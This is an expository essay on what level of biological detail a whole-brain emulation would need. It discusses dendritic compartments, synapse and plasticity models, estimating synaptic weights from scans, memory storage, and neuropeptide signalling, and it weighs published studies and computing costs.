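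A synapse's effect depends on its position because voltage fades as it spreads. *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo* (Cornejo, Bouazza-Arostegui and colleagues) reports that the signal from an isolated input shrinks greatly along the dendrites of living animals. Synapses on the same branch can therefore strengthen each other's effects much more than synapses on different branches can.

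Suppose a neuron has four synapses, $A_1$ and $A_2$ on one branch and $B_1$ and $B_2$ on another. Any one of them alone raises the soma's voltage by 1 mV. Two on different branches raise it by 2 mV, but two on the same branch raise it by 3 mV. If the neuron needs 2.5 mV to fire, $A_1$ and $A_2$ together make it fire, and so do $B_1$ and $B_2$, but $A_1$ and $B_1$ do not, and neither do $A_2$ and $B_2$.

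A point neuron with threshold $\theta$ can't do this, whatever weights the modeller gives its synapses. To fire for both clustered pairs, it needs

$$w_{A1} + w_{A2} \ge \theta \quad \text{and} \quad w_{B1} + w_{B2} \ge \theta,$$

so the four weights must add up to at least $2\theta$. To stay silent for the scattered pairs, it needs

$$w_{A1} + w_{B1} < \theta \quad \text{and} \quad w_{A2} + w_{B2} < \theta,$$

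so the same four weights must add up to less than $2\theta$. Hodgkin–Huxley channels at the soma would not help, because the soma would still receive only the total. But three simple units could do it, one for each branch and one for the soma.

### What one model neuron can compute

In 2003, Poirazi, Brannon and Mel proposed this kind of replacement for a detailed model of a hippocampal pyramidal cell. A two-layer artificial network could predict the cell's average firing rate. *Dendrites and Efficiency* explains that the hidden layer represents the nonlinear dendrites and the output layer represents the threshold at the soma.

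Predicting individual spikes is harder. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) trained artificial networks to reproduce the output of a detailed model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, millisecond by millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers, but one hidden layer was enough when the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the model cell. NMDA receptors therefore account for most of the complexity in this model. The number of layers measures how hard the cell is to imitate with one kind of network, not how many stages of processing it contains.

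The same research group turned this difficulty into a score for comparing cells. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2026) found that models of human pyramidal neurons were harder to imitate than models of rat ones, and attributed the difference mainly to the size and branching of human dendrites and to their NMDA receptors. The review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports earlier modelling consistent with this, in which a model human neuron from layers 2 and 3 could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat neuron.

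BFHU's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), a press release about the *PNAS* study, offers the result as a possible explanation for human cognitive abilities. A comparison of single model cells is weak evidence for that explanation, but it is a reason to worry that a simplified neuron model that works in a mouse emulation might fail in a human one.

*What can a neuron compute* (2026) goes further by training a single model neuron to perform tasks. Its method, TwinProp, uses a deep network that imitates a detailed model of a rat layer 5 cell. Because the deep network is easy to differentiate, an algorithm can calculate how to change each synapse's strength and position to reduce the cell's errors. The trained cell classified images and sounds much more accurately than a LIF neuron or a simple weighted sum. It also solved 10-bit parity, which means deciding whether an odd number of ten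 inputs are active. This is hard because changing any one input reverses the correct answer. Removing the dendritic nonlinearities or collapsing the dendrites into a simpler shape markedly reduced performance.

These studies show what a cell with such dendrites could do, given suitable inputs and well-placed synapses, but not that neurons in a brain do it. TwinProp chose the position of every synapse with an algorithm that no brain is known to use. Bicknell and Hausser (2021) wrote that it was unknown whether neurons can learn to exploit their dendrites, then derived a learning rule that allowed a detailed model neuron to do so. That makes it more plausible that real neurons can do this, but it is still a result about a model. And if brains made heavy use of such computations, it would be a little surprising that Lynn's weighted sums predicted the median hippocampal neuron so well, even given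 that correlated inputs can hide interactions.

### What dendrites do in living mice

Recordings from behaving animals are better evidence, but those published in 2026 support different conclusions. *Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons* (Noguchi, Terada et al., July 2026) reported that dendrites in CA3, a region of the hippocampus, form several independent computational units. The team imaged voltage in the dendrites and somas of place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location, while mice explored virtual environments for drops of water.

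*Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (UT Southwestern, 2026) reports that dendrites mostly matched the soma in familiar environments. When the researchers moved the reward, the soma adjusted quickly but some dendrites kept their old pattern. In a new environment, some dendrites changed first and the soma followed. *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) adds that the distant dendrites led in new environments, while those near the soma stayed more closely tied to it.

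If a branch can still represent an old reward location after the soma has stopped doing so, the neuron has an internal state that can't be read from its spikes. A point neuron has nowhere to store such a state. But Gabrielle Girardeau, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told Mesa that some of the branches' apparent independence might come from the surrounding network, because CA3 cells are densely interconnected. A branch might keep its old pattern because the cells that send it input keep theirs. In that case, a network of point neurons could store the same information in the firing of those other cells, though it might still combine the inputs incorrectly.

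Adam Cohen's laboratory at Harvard has found much less independence in CA1, the neighbouring region. In its recordings from mice navigating a virtual environment, two or three electrical compartments (the soma, the basal dendrites below it and the apical dendrites above it) captured most of a neuron's voltage dynamics. Fast dendritic spikes were almost always somatic spikes that had travelled back up the dendrites, so they were usually a result of the neuron's firing rather than its cause.

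The laboratory saw a similar pattern in CA2. In *A dendrite-resolved, in vivo transfer function from spike patterns to dendritic Ca2+*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) recorded both voltage and calcium. In two hours of recordings they saw only 57 events confined to a dendrite, all in 4 of the 12 cells. They concluded that dendrites in these cells "typically do not act as autonomous calculators", but cautioned that CA2 may be unusual because its synapses resist many forms of long-term strengthening.

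*Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo* (Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied layer 2/3 pyramidal cells in the part of mouse cortex that receives whisker signals. In awake mice, it found 3.25 local dendritic events per minute, compared with 77 somatic spikes per minute travelling back into the dendrites. It found no case of a local event triggering a spike at the soma. Smaller voltage fluctuations were correlated even between branches more than 300 micrometres apart, at 0.50 in awake mice and 0.73 under anaesthesia. Measurement noise lowered both figures, so the true correlations were probably higher.

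When Wong-Campos and colleagues used light to stimulate a single branch, the voltage rose mainly in that branch. They therefore attribute most of the correlation between branches to similar inputs, and less of it to current flowing between branches, so the correlation may be weaker support for a model with few compartments than it seems. A three-compartment model might reproduce such a neuron well while its branches receive similar inputs, but fail when the inputs diverge. The mice were either anaesthetised or quietly awake, so the experiment did not test whether inputs diverge during a demanding task. Other researchers have reported that calcium activity in the apical dendrites of these cells decouples from activity in the soma during REM sleep.

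The evidence from CA1 is also mixed. Researchers who made another set of recordings, using a microscope that corrects for the animal's movements, stressed how common isolated dendritic events are. *Functional architecture of intracellular oscillations in hippocampal dendrites* reports that the rate of local events varies between parts of the dendritic tree and with whether the mouse is running. In CA3, Balind, Lükő and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons*, linked several types of dendritic calcium spike to changes in neurons' activity during navigation.

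These experiments differ in brain region, task and imaging method, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. The CA3 study suggests that the task is important, since activity in the dendrites differed from activity in the soma mainly after something had changed. A simplified neuron model could therefore pass a test in a familiar environment but fail when the emulation had to learn.

Even the Harvard results cast some doubt on point neurons. In CA1, slow voltage rises in the apical dendrites drove bursts of spikes at the soma, which is a reason to give those dendrites their own compartment. In CA2, small voltage differences between branches produced large differences in calcium, which helps control long-term plasticity. A model might therefore have enough compartments to predict a neuron's spikes but too few to predict how its synapses change.

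### The cost of compartments

The number of compartments makes an enormous difference to the computer. By the counting method used for the earlier table, Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with three compartments need

$$3 \times 1{,}200 \times 1{,}000 \times 10^{11} = 3.6 \times 10^{17}$$

operations per second for a whole human brain. El Capitan could in theory perform them almost five times faster than real time. Neurons with 10⁴ compartments would need about 3,300 times as many operations.

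Three compartments would not solve the four-synapse problem if both branches belonged to the apical dendrites, because the model would merge them. A middle option is to give a separate compartment to each region that can produce its own NMDA spike. If every neuron had 25 such regions, as in the human model cell, the emulation would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly the capacity of two El Capitan supercomputers. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that an emulation could include branch-level events with far fewer than 10⁴ compartments per neuron.

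Real simulations have needed far more computing than such counts imply. The 2006 cortex model in Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, run with a program called SPLIT, had 22 million six-compartment neurons and 11 billion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 5,942 seconds on a machine with a nominal speed of 1.15 × 10¹³ operations per second. That is about 3 × 10⁹ operations of machine capacity per neuron for each simulated second, some 430 times the count for six compartments. Most of the load came from the synapses, which the count leaves out, and processors rarely reach their nominal speed. The estimates above are therefore closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

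The Blue Brain Project, which began in Switzerland in 2005, put much more detail into far fewer cells. In 2008 it was modelling a single column of cortex, with about 10,000 neurons of realistic shape and 10⁸ synapses, and its researchers hoped eventually to model whole mammalian brains. In 2015 Markram and colleagues published the main result, a reconstruction of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. They used an algorithm to place synapses where branches of the model neurons came close together, subject to statistics from experiments, rather than tracing the wiring from one animal. The project ended in 2024 without a simulation of a whole mouse brain at that level of detail.

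Two later models are closer to whole nervous systems. In 2024 Zhao, Wang and colleagues published BAAIWorm, which simulates 136 of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* with many compartments each and connects them to a simulated body. The virtual worm zigzags towards food much as real worms do. The team took the wiring from the worm's connectome, but adjusted the connection strengths until the network's activity resembled recordings. In 2025 Anton Arkhipov, Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with 9 million multicompartment neurons and 26 billion synapses. The cells' shapes and electrical properties came from a database of recorded mouse neurons, so the model did not represent any particular mouse.

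Both show that large compartmental simulations are feasible. They are weak evidence that compartments are necessary, because testing that requires comparing each network with a point-neuron version tuned with equal care. The worm's successful movement, for instance, might be due more to the fitted connection strengths than to the detail of its neurons.

### Channel densities that a scan does not show

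The main practical objection to modelling dendrites in detail is that nobody knows how to set their parameters. An electron microscope can show the shape of a dendrite and the position of its synapses, but not how many channels of each type are in its membrane. A neuron modelled as 10,000 compartments, with ten types of channel in each, has 100,000 unknown densities. Sandberg and Bostrom called estimating parameters from images the hardest and least understood problem in interpreting a scan.

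Recordings of electrical activity don't fully solve it, because many sets of densities can fit the same data. A single compartment at rest shows why. If it has channels with conductances $g_k$ and reversal voltages $E_k$, its resting voltage is

$$V = \frac{\sum_k g_k E_k}{\sum_k g_k}.$$

Doubling every conductance in a cell leaves its resting voltage unchanged, so a recording at rest cannot distinguish the original cell from the doubled one. But if the conductances $g_k$ stay fixed, a small added current $I$ changes the voltage by about $I/\sum_k g_k$, so the cell with twice the conductance responds half as much. Two models that fit the same data equally well can therefore predict different voltages when the input changes.

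Defenders of detailed models can reply that an emulation could use any set of densities that gives the right responses under all the conditions the brain will meet, even if they aren't the true densities. Many such sets exist, which could make one easier to find. Densities also probably follow regular patterns. Wu and colleagues predicted calcium signals across 476 dendritic and somatic locations with only two fitted numbers for each, explaining 88 per cent of the variation. One of those numbers, the voltage at which calcium starts to flow in, consistently rose with distance from the soma across cells. If other properties follow similar rules, a modeller could infer many densities from a cell's type and shape. Protein staining of the scanned tissue could supply others, and a model with three compartments would have only about 30 densities to find.

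This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the phrase "under all the conditions". Eve Marder's laboratory has found that crab neural circuits with nearly identical rhythms at one temperature can behave differently when the temperature changes. A human brain keeps a steadier temperature than a crab's, but its chemistry changes between sleep, stress and concentration. The equations may also be incomplete. *Analysis of dendritic input currents during place field dynamics* describes a detailed CA1 model that does not reproduce several measured properties of dendritic calcium spikes, and its developers knew of no other CA1 model that reproduced them all. When such a model doesn't match a recording, a modeller can't easily tell whether the channel densities are wrong or a mechanism is missing.

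## How much detail a model synapse needs

Besides a neuron model, an emulation needs a rule for what a synapse does when a spike arrives. The simplest rule gives each connection one fixed weight, as Shiu and colleagues did in their fly model. Another gives each synapse a few numbers that change with use. Sandberg and Bostrom favoured this option in 2008 because they thought that a weight alone was very likely too simple, but that a handful of changing variables would cover most of what experimenters had observed. The most detailed option is to simulate the synapse's biochemistry, including about 200 chemical species involved in plasticity.

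A model synapse may not need a separate variable for each of 200 chemical species. Ajay and Bhalla, cited by Sandberg and Bostrom, suggest that many of the reactions duplicate each other and serve only a few functions, such as starting and maintaining a change in synaptic strength. A simple rule for each function might then replace the chemistry, but the rules would have to include some randomness. Most excitatory synapses sit on dendritic spines, tiny bulbs that contain very few copies of some molecules, so a chemical switch that is stable in a larger volume can flip by chance in a spine.

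### Why synapses dominate memory

A human brain has thousands of synapses for every neuron, so adding a byte to the synapse model increases storage far more than adding a byte to the neuron model. For a spiking network, Sandberg and Bostrom allow 8 bytes for each of 10¹⁵ connections, with 4 bytes to identify the connected neuron and 4 for the synapse's state. That comes to 8,000 terabytes. If each of the 10¹¹ neurons had 100 bytes, the neurons would add only 10 terabytes.

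Four bytes can distinguish only about 4 billion neurons, so a simple list of connections in a human brain needs five bytes for each address. With one further byte for each variable, the three options compare as follows:

| Synapse model | Bytes per synapse | Total for 10¹⁵ synapses |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed weight | 6 | 6,000 terabytes |
| Four changing variables | 9 | 9,000 terabytes |
| 200 chemical concentrations | 205 | 205,000 terabytes |

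A synapse with four variables needs only half again as much storage as one with a fixed weight, because the address takes up most of the space in both. Full biochemistry needs about 34 times as much storage as a fixed weight. El Capitan is fast enough for all the single-compartment neuron models, but it has between 5,000 and 6,000 terabytes of memory and could not quite hold even the fixed weights. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore regard memory and the speed of links between processors, rather than processing power, as the main hardware obstacles to simulating mammalian brains. Linssen and Koene note that some models store a value in 8 bits or fewer, and that small savings per synapse add up across a brain.

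### Short-term plasticity

A synapse's response to a spike depends on how recently it was active. The sending side keeps a limited stock of vesicles, small packets of transmitter, ready for release. Each spike uses part of the stock, which takes time to refill. At some synapses, calcium left over from earlier spikes also makes the next spike release a larger fraction of what remains.

In 1998 Tsodyks, Pawelzik and Markram published a model that captures both effects with two variables. Let $x$ be the fraction of the stock that is available and $u$ the fraction of it that a spike releases. Between spikes,

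$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{1-x}{\tau_{rec}}, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = -\frac{u}{\tau_{fac}}.$$

When a spike arrives, the model makes three calculations in order:

$$u \leftarrow u + U(1-u), \qquad r = ux, \qquad x \leftarrow x - r.$$

$U$ is the fraction of its stock that a rested synapse releases, and $r$ is the amount released. The stock refills with time constant $\tau_{rec}$, and the effect of leftover calcium fades with time constant $\tau_{fac}$. The receiving neuron's response is $wr$, where $w$ is the synapse's weight.

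Take a synapse with $U = 0.5$, $\tau_{rec} = 800$ milliseconds and a $\tau_{fac}$ so short that $u$ is 0.5 at every spike. The first spike releases 0.50 of the stock and leaves 0.50. If the next spike comes 50 milliseconds later, the stock has recovered only to

$$x = 1 - 0.50\,e^{-50/800} = 0.53,$$

so the second spike releases 0.27. A third spike after another 50 milliseconds releases 0.15. A synapse with a fixed weight would produce three equal responses. Other parameters give the opposite pattern. With $U = 0.1$, $\tau_{rec} = 100$ milliseconds and $\tau_{fac} = 1{,}000$ milliseconds, the three releases are 0.10, 0.17 and 0.22.

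A fixed weight can match the depressing synapse's average response at only one firing rate. When steady firing doubles from 20 to 40 spikes per second, the synapse's release rises by less than 5 per cent, from 1.14 to 1.19 times its full stock per second, whereas a fixed weight would double its effect. Just after the rate changes, release jumps by about half, then falls back within a few spikes. The synapse therefore responds much more strongly to changes in firing rate than to the rate itself. Shiu and colleagues could probably ignore this because they mostly tested whether a neuron switched on. It is harder to ignore in hearing and movement, where Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that short-term plasticity matters.

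Simulating this extra detail is feasible. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that it takes one to three variables per synapse, and the 22-million-neuron cortex simulation of 2006 already included depression and facilitation. Scanning a dead brain would lose the current values of $x$ and $u$, but these return to their resting values within seconds anyway. Finding $U$ and the two time constants is harder. They depend partly on which cell types the synapse connects, since the same axon can have depressing synapses onto one type of neuron and facilitating synapses onto another. Recordings from each pair of types could supply typical values, but not the differences between individual synapses.

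### Rules for lasting change

Long-term plasticity requires a rule for changing the weight itself. The simplest rules for spiking neurons use only the timing of spikes. Let $\Delta t$ be the time from a spike in the sending neuron to a spike in the receiving one. Then

$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A_+\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau} & \text{if } \Delta t > 0,\\ -A_-\,e^{\Delta t/\tau} & \text{if } \Delta t < 0. \end{cases}$$

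The synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires first and weakens if it fires second. $A_+$ sets the largest increase and $A_-$ the largest decrease. With a typical $\tau$ of 20 milliseconds, spikes 10 milliseconds apart produce 61 per cent of the largest change, and spikes 100 milliseconds apart produce less than 1 per cent. The rule needs almost no extra storage, because a program can keep one fading record of recent spikes for each neuron instead of one for each synapse.

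Spike times don't fully determine what happens, however. Von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, cite experiments in which the voltage of the receiving cell decided whether a synapse strengthened or weakened. Calcium-based rules can account for this, because the calcium that enters through NMDA receptors depends on the local voltage. In a model that Graupner and Brunel published in 2012, a moderate amount of calcium weakens the synapse and a larger amount strengthens it. Without its noise and a term that stabilises the result, their rule is

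$$\tau_\rho\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \gamma_p(1-\rho)\,\Theta(c-\theta_p) - \gamma_d\,\rho\,\Theta(c-\theta_d).$$

Here $\rho$ is the synapse's strength on a scale from 0 to 1, $c$ is its calcium concentration, and $\tau_\rho$ sets how fast $\rho$ changes. $\Theta$ is 1 when the quantity in brackets is positive and 0 otherwise. The synapse weakens when calcium rises above the lower threshold $\theta_d$. Above $\theta_p$, a strengthening term is also active, and it outweighs the weakening if $\gamma_p$ is large enough. With suitable parameters, the rule reproduces the effects of spike order even though it has no term for order.

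The calcium rule adds only one variable to each synapse, but it may also require a more detailed neuron model. Wu and colleagues' CA2 recordings showed that calcium can differ greatly between branches, but a point neuron would give every synapse the same voltage.

Neither rule in its basic form can connect events that are seconds apart. In 2017 Bittner and colleagues in Jeffrey Magee's laboratory described a form of learning in the hippocampus that can, which they named behavioural-timescale plasticity. A long electrical event in the dendrites of a CA1 neuron strengthened synapses that had been active up to several seconds before or after it. A single event could be enough to make the neuron fire when the animal was at a new location.

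To imitate plasticity triggered by a dendritic event, a modeller can give each synapse a trace that jumps when the synapse is active and then decays. When the event arrives, each synapse changes in proportion to its remaining trace. About half of the trace remains after one second if its time constant is 1.5 seconds, compared with about 2 × 10⁻²² of it if the time constant is the 20 milliseconds of the spike-timing rule. The trace adds one variable per synapse, and this version covers only activity before the event. Later experiments found that the event can also weaken synapses that are already strong, so the change must also depend on the synapse's current weight.

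Von Hünerbein and colleagues make a broader argument that dendritic compartments are necessary for powerful learning. A synapse on a point neuron has access to the activity of the two cells it connects, and perhaps to a chemical signal that spreads slowly through the tissue. None of these tells it how its own neuron went wrong. In a model by Urbanczik and Senn that they review, the dendrite predicts the soma's activity while other inputs push the soma towards a target. Dendritic synapses then change in proportion to

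$$[\varphi(u) - \varphi(v^*)]\,r_{pre},$$

where $\varphi(u)$ is the firing rate that the soma's voltage $u$ produces, $\varphi(v^*)$ is the rate that the dendrite predicts, and $r_{pre}$ is the firing rate of the sending neuron. The difference between the two rates is an error signal that each synapse can use locally.

This shows that neurons with dendrites can learn well, but not that brains learn this way. The model needs only two compartments, so it is an argument against point neurons but not for thousands of compartments. Von Hünerbein and colleagues cite a 2017 study as evidence that dendrites and somas can behave differently. It found several times more dendritic than somatic spikes in freely moving animals. Wong-Campos and colleagues found the reverse, though in a different brain region and in mice at rest.

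No one knows whether rules like these can cover every kind of lasting change. Sandberg and Bostrom left open the possibility that an emulation would have to simulate part of the gene network that regulates plasticity. Because gene expression changes slowly, a program could update it much less often than the voltages.

### An emulation that cannot learn

Without long-term plasticity, an emulation might still work well for a short time. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that working memory may consist of self-sustaining activity in the prefrontal cortex, and that short-term changes in synapses may account for some kinds of habituation. Such an emulation could therefore perhaps hold a conversation, use old skills and recall events from before the scan, but it would lose track of the conversation once the neural activity holding it in memory changed.

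Their comparison with anterograde amnesia may even understate the impairment, because people with this condition can still learn some things. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, got better at tracing shapes in a mirror over several days, although he did not remember having practised. An emulation whose synapses were all fixed could not do that. It might also struggle to control its body. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulated brain could use a generic model of the spinal cord, but they expect the two to need months to adapt, during which the simulated body would be essentially paralysed. Without lasting plasticity, the brain and the spinal cord model could not adapt at all.

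### Estimating strength from an image

An emulation of a particular person also needs the right starting weights. Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that images could reveal them, partly because of silent synapses. These synapses lack working AMPA receptors, so they pass almost no current at the resting voltage, but they look the same as active synapses under an electron microscope. A modeller who estimated strength from appearance would set their weights too high. Staining the tissue for AMPA receptors could solve this.

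Later work on synapse size is more encouraging. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, examined a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres. They looked for pairs of synapses that connected the same axon to the same dendrite. Such synapses have experienced nearly the same activity, so a precise learning process should make them the same size. The spines in these pairs had nearly identical volumes, with a median coefficient of variation of 8.3 per cent. Spines that shared an axon but were on different dendrites were no more alike than random pairs.

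Spine volumes in the block varied by a factor of 60. Bartol and colleagues calculated that this range includes about 26 sizes that an observer could tell apart with 69 per cent accuracy, each roughly 18 per cent larger than the one before. That corresponds to 4.7 bits, so one byte is more than enough to store a synapse's size. The estimate depends on only 17 pairs, seven of them from two other animals, and excludes an unusual group of three synapses that matched less well.

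Such precision is surprising because transmitter release is unreliable. If each spike causes release with probability $p$, averaging out the randomness to a coefficient of variation $CV$ takes

$$n = \frac{1-p}{p\,CV^2}$$

spikes. For $p = 0.1$ and $CV = 0.083$, that is 1,306 spikes, or about 22 minutes at one spike per second. A learning rule that responds fully to every pair of spikes would probably produce sizes that vary much more, so an emulation might need a slower process that averages over minutes.

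Synapses in the cortex may store less information in their size. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* mapped connections between layer 2/3 cells in the mouse visual cortex and found that synapse size was well described as the sum of two parts, one with two possible values and one that varied continuously. When two synapses joined the same pair of cells, only the two-valued part was strongly correlated between them. The continuous part may be mostly random fluctuation. If so, learning might set only about one bit in each of these synapses, though measuring their full size would still help an emulation reproduce the brain's activity at the time of the scan.

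Synapse size is useful for estimating weights only if it predicts strength. Simone Holler and colleagues tested this directly in 2021. They recorded from connected pairs of pyramidal cells in slices of mouse cortex, then used an electron microscope to find the synapses between those cells. Larger synapses produced proportionally larger responses. This is the best evidence that a scan can provide weights, but it covers only one kind of connection in one region.

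According to the University of Zurich's account of the study, each synapse has several sites that can release a vesicle at the same time. Two synapses with the same average strength can therefore behave differently. A synapse with two sites that each release with probability 0.5 sends one vesicle per spike on average, as does one with ten sites and a probability of 0.1. But the first uses half its ready vesicles on a single spike and the second a tenth, so the first will weaken much faster during a burst.

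Older recordings also suggest that release probability matters. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* describes an experiment by Markram and colleagues on layer 5 cells in rats. The size of the response varied 20-fold between connections but was only weakly related to the number of synapses. Markram's team concluded from simulations that differences in release probability were the main cause of the variation. Counting synapses may work better in flies, where *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila* found that counts are a reasonable substitute for measuring contact area. But it also notes that two connections with equal counts may have different strengths.

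In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that inferring function from structure was still an unsolved problem. Electron microscopy reveals little about which receptors a synapse has. The group sees more promise in expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve synapses while molecular labels mark their proteins.

### Where neuroscientists think memories are stored

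Even perfect synaptic weights would not be enough if the brain stored memories somewhere else. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) conclude in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* that most studies support a role for synapses in storing memories, but that conclusive evidence is still missing. Other candidates for memory storage include lasting changes in ion channels, axon insulation and the chemical marks that regulate genes.

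For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory (a response rate of 12.1 per cent), and 279 had an abstract at a recent conference on computational and systems neuroscience (7.3 per cent).

In all, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. But there was no consensus on which features someone would have to measure to read a memory. A majority thought this would require recording the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. The two answers are compatible, since a memory could consist of synaptic strengths that can be measured only by examining the synapse's proteins.

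The survey also asked whether a brain well preserved with chemical fixative and then stored at very low temperature would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median respondent put the chance at 41 per cent, but answers clustered near 10 and 75 per cent. Respondents gave a median 40 per cent chance that an emulation would reproduce the original animal's memories if researchers had recorded only from other members of the species, and 62 per cent if they had also recorded from that animal's own cells. Many respondents thus seem to doubt that structure and typical values for each cell type are enough to reproduce those memories.

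These figures measure opinion, and people with an interest in the subject may have been more likely to reply. The median estimate for decoding memories was 30 per cent among memory researchers and 50 per cent among the others, but there were so few memory researchers that the difference could be due to chance. The median respondent expected the first emulation of a roundworm around 2045, of a mouse around 2065 and of a human around 2125.

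### Signals that bypass synapses

Brains also use chemical signals that no wiring diagram shows. Neuropeptides and neuromodulators such as dopamine can spread through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron with the right receptor. They can change how easily a neuron fires or how strongly its synapses act, so the same wiring can produce different activity. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 neuromodulators and thought modelling all their interactions was probably crucial. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most brain models still leave them out.

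The reason is a lack of knowledge about which cells release each substance, which cells have receptors for it and what it does to them, rather than a lack of storage. Sandberg and Bostrom consider dividing the brain into cubes 10 micrometres wide and tracking the concentrations in each. They give the number of cubes as 1.4 × 10¹⁸, but their formula gives 1.4 × 10¹². With the smaller number, storing one byte per cube for each of 200 substances would take 280 terabytes, about 3 per cent of the storage for synapses with four variables.

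The roundworm *C. elegans* provides the best test of how much this matters. *Ising dynamics on multilayer networks with heterogeneous layers* (2025) compares two maps of the connections between 281 of its neurons. The average neuron has about 8 connections through synapses but about 79 through neuropeptides and related signals. These are possible routes, which may or may not carry much information.

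In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how signals pass between neurons. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms and recorded calcium levels in the others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. They then compared the responses with predictions from a model based on the worm's connectome. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but overall the model predicted the size of responses worse than guessing the average for every pair. Fitting the strength and sign of each connection to the data improved the predictions, though agreement remained poor.

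Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides normally. The wiring predicted these worms' responses somewhat better than normal worms' responses. The team also found 53 pairs of neurons in which a signal passed in normal worms but not in mutants. These pairs may communicate entirely outside synapses. Some of their signals arrived in under a second, as fast as many that travel through the wiring. A model that included neuropeptides only as a slow background influence would leave out these fast signals.

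A later analysis of the same recordings suggests that the worm's wiring predicts neural responses better than it first appeared to. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* fitted a simple linear model that allowed connections only where the worm has synapses. In animals not used for fitting, the model predicted responses 92 per cent as well as the reproducibility of the measurements allowed. Models with shuffled wiring did much worse, and adding connections outside the connectome did not improve the predictions. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) also combined the worm's wiring with parameters inferred from recordings and closely reproduced the activity of neurons that control forward and backward movement.

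The poor predictions in 2023 may therefore have come more from wrong assumptions about synapses and timing than from missing neuropeptides. Neuropeptides still matter, because disabling their release removed some signals. A fitted model without them can compensate by sending the same influence along a chain of synapses, but it might then fail when the worm's chemical state changes. The successful models also relied on recordings of neural activity, which an emulator working only from a preserved brain would not have.

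It is unclear how far the result applies to people. Randi and colleagues point out that diffusion works well in a very small animal, and that neuropeptides may act more slowly, more weakly or over a smaller part of a large brain. But neurons in the human cortex make neuropeptides and their receptors. An electron microscope can show the large, dark-centred vesicles that contain neuropeptides, but not which neuropeptides are inside or which neighbouring cells can respond to them.
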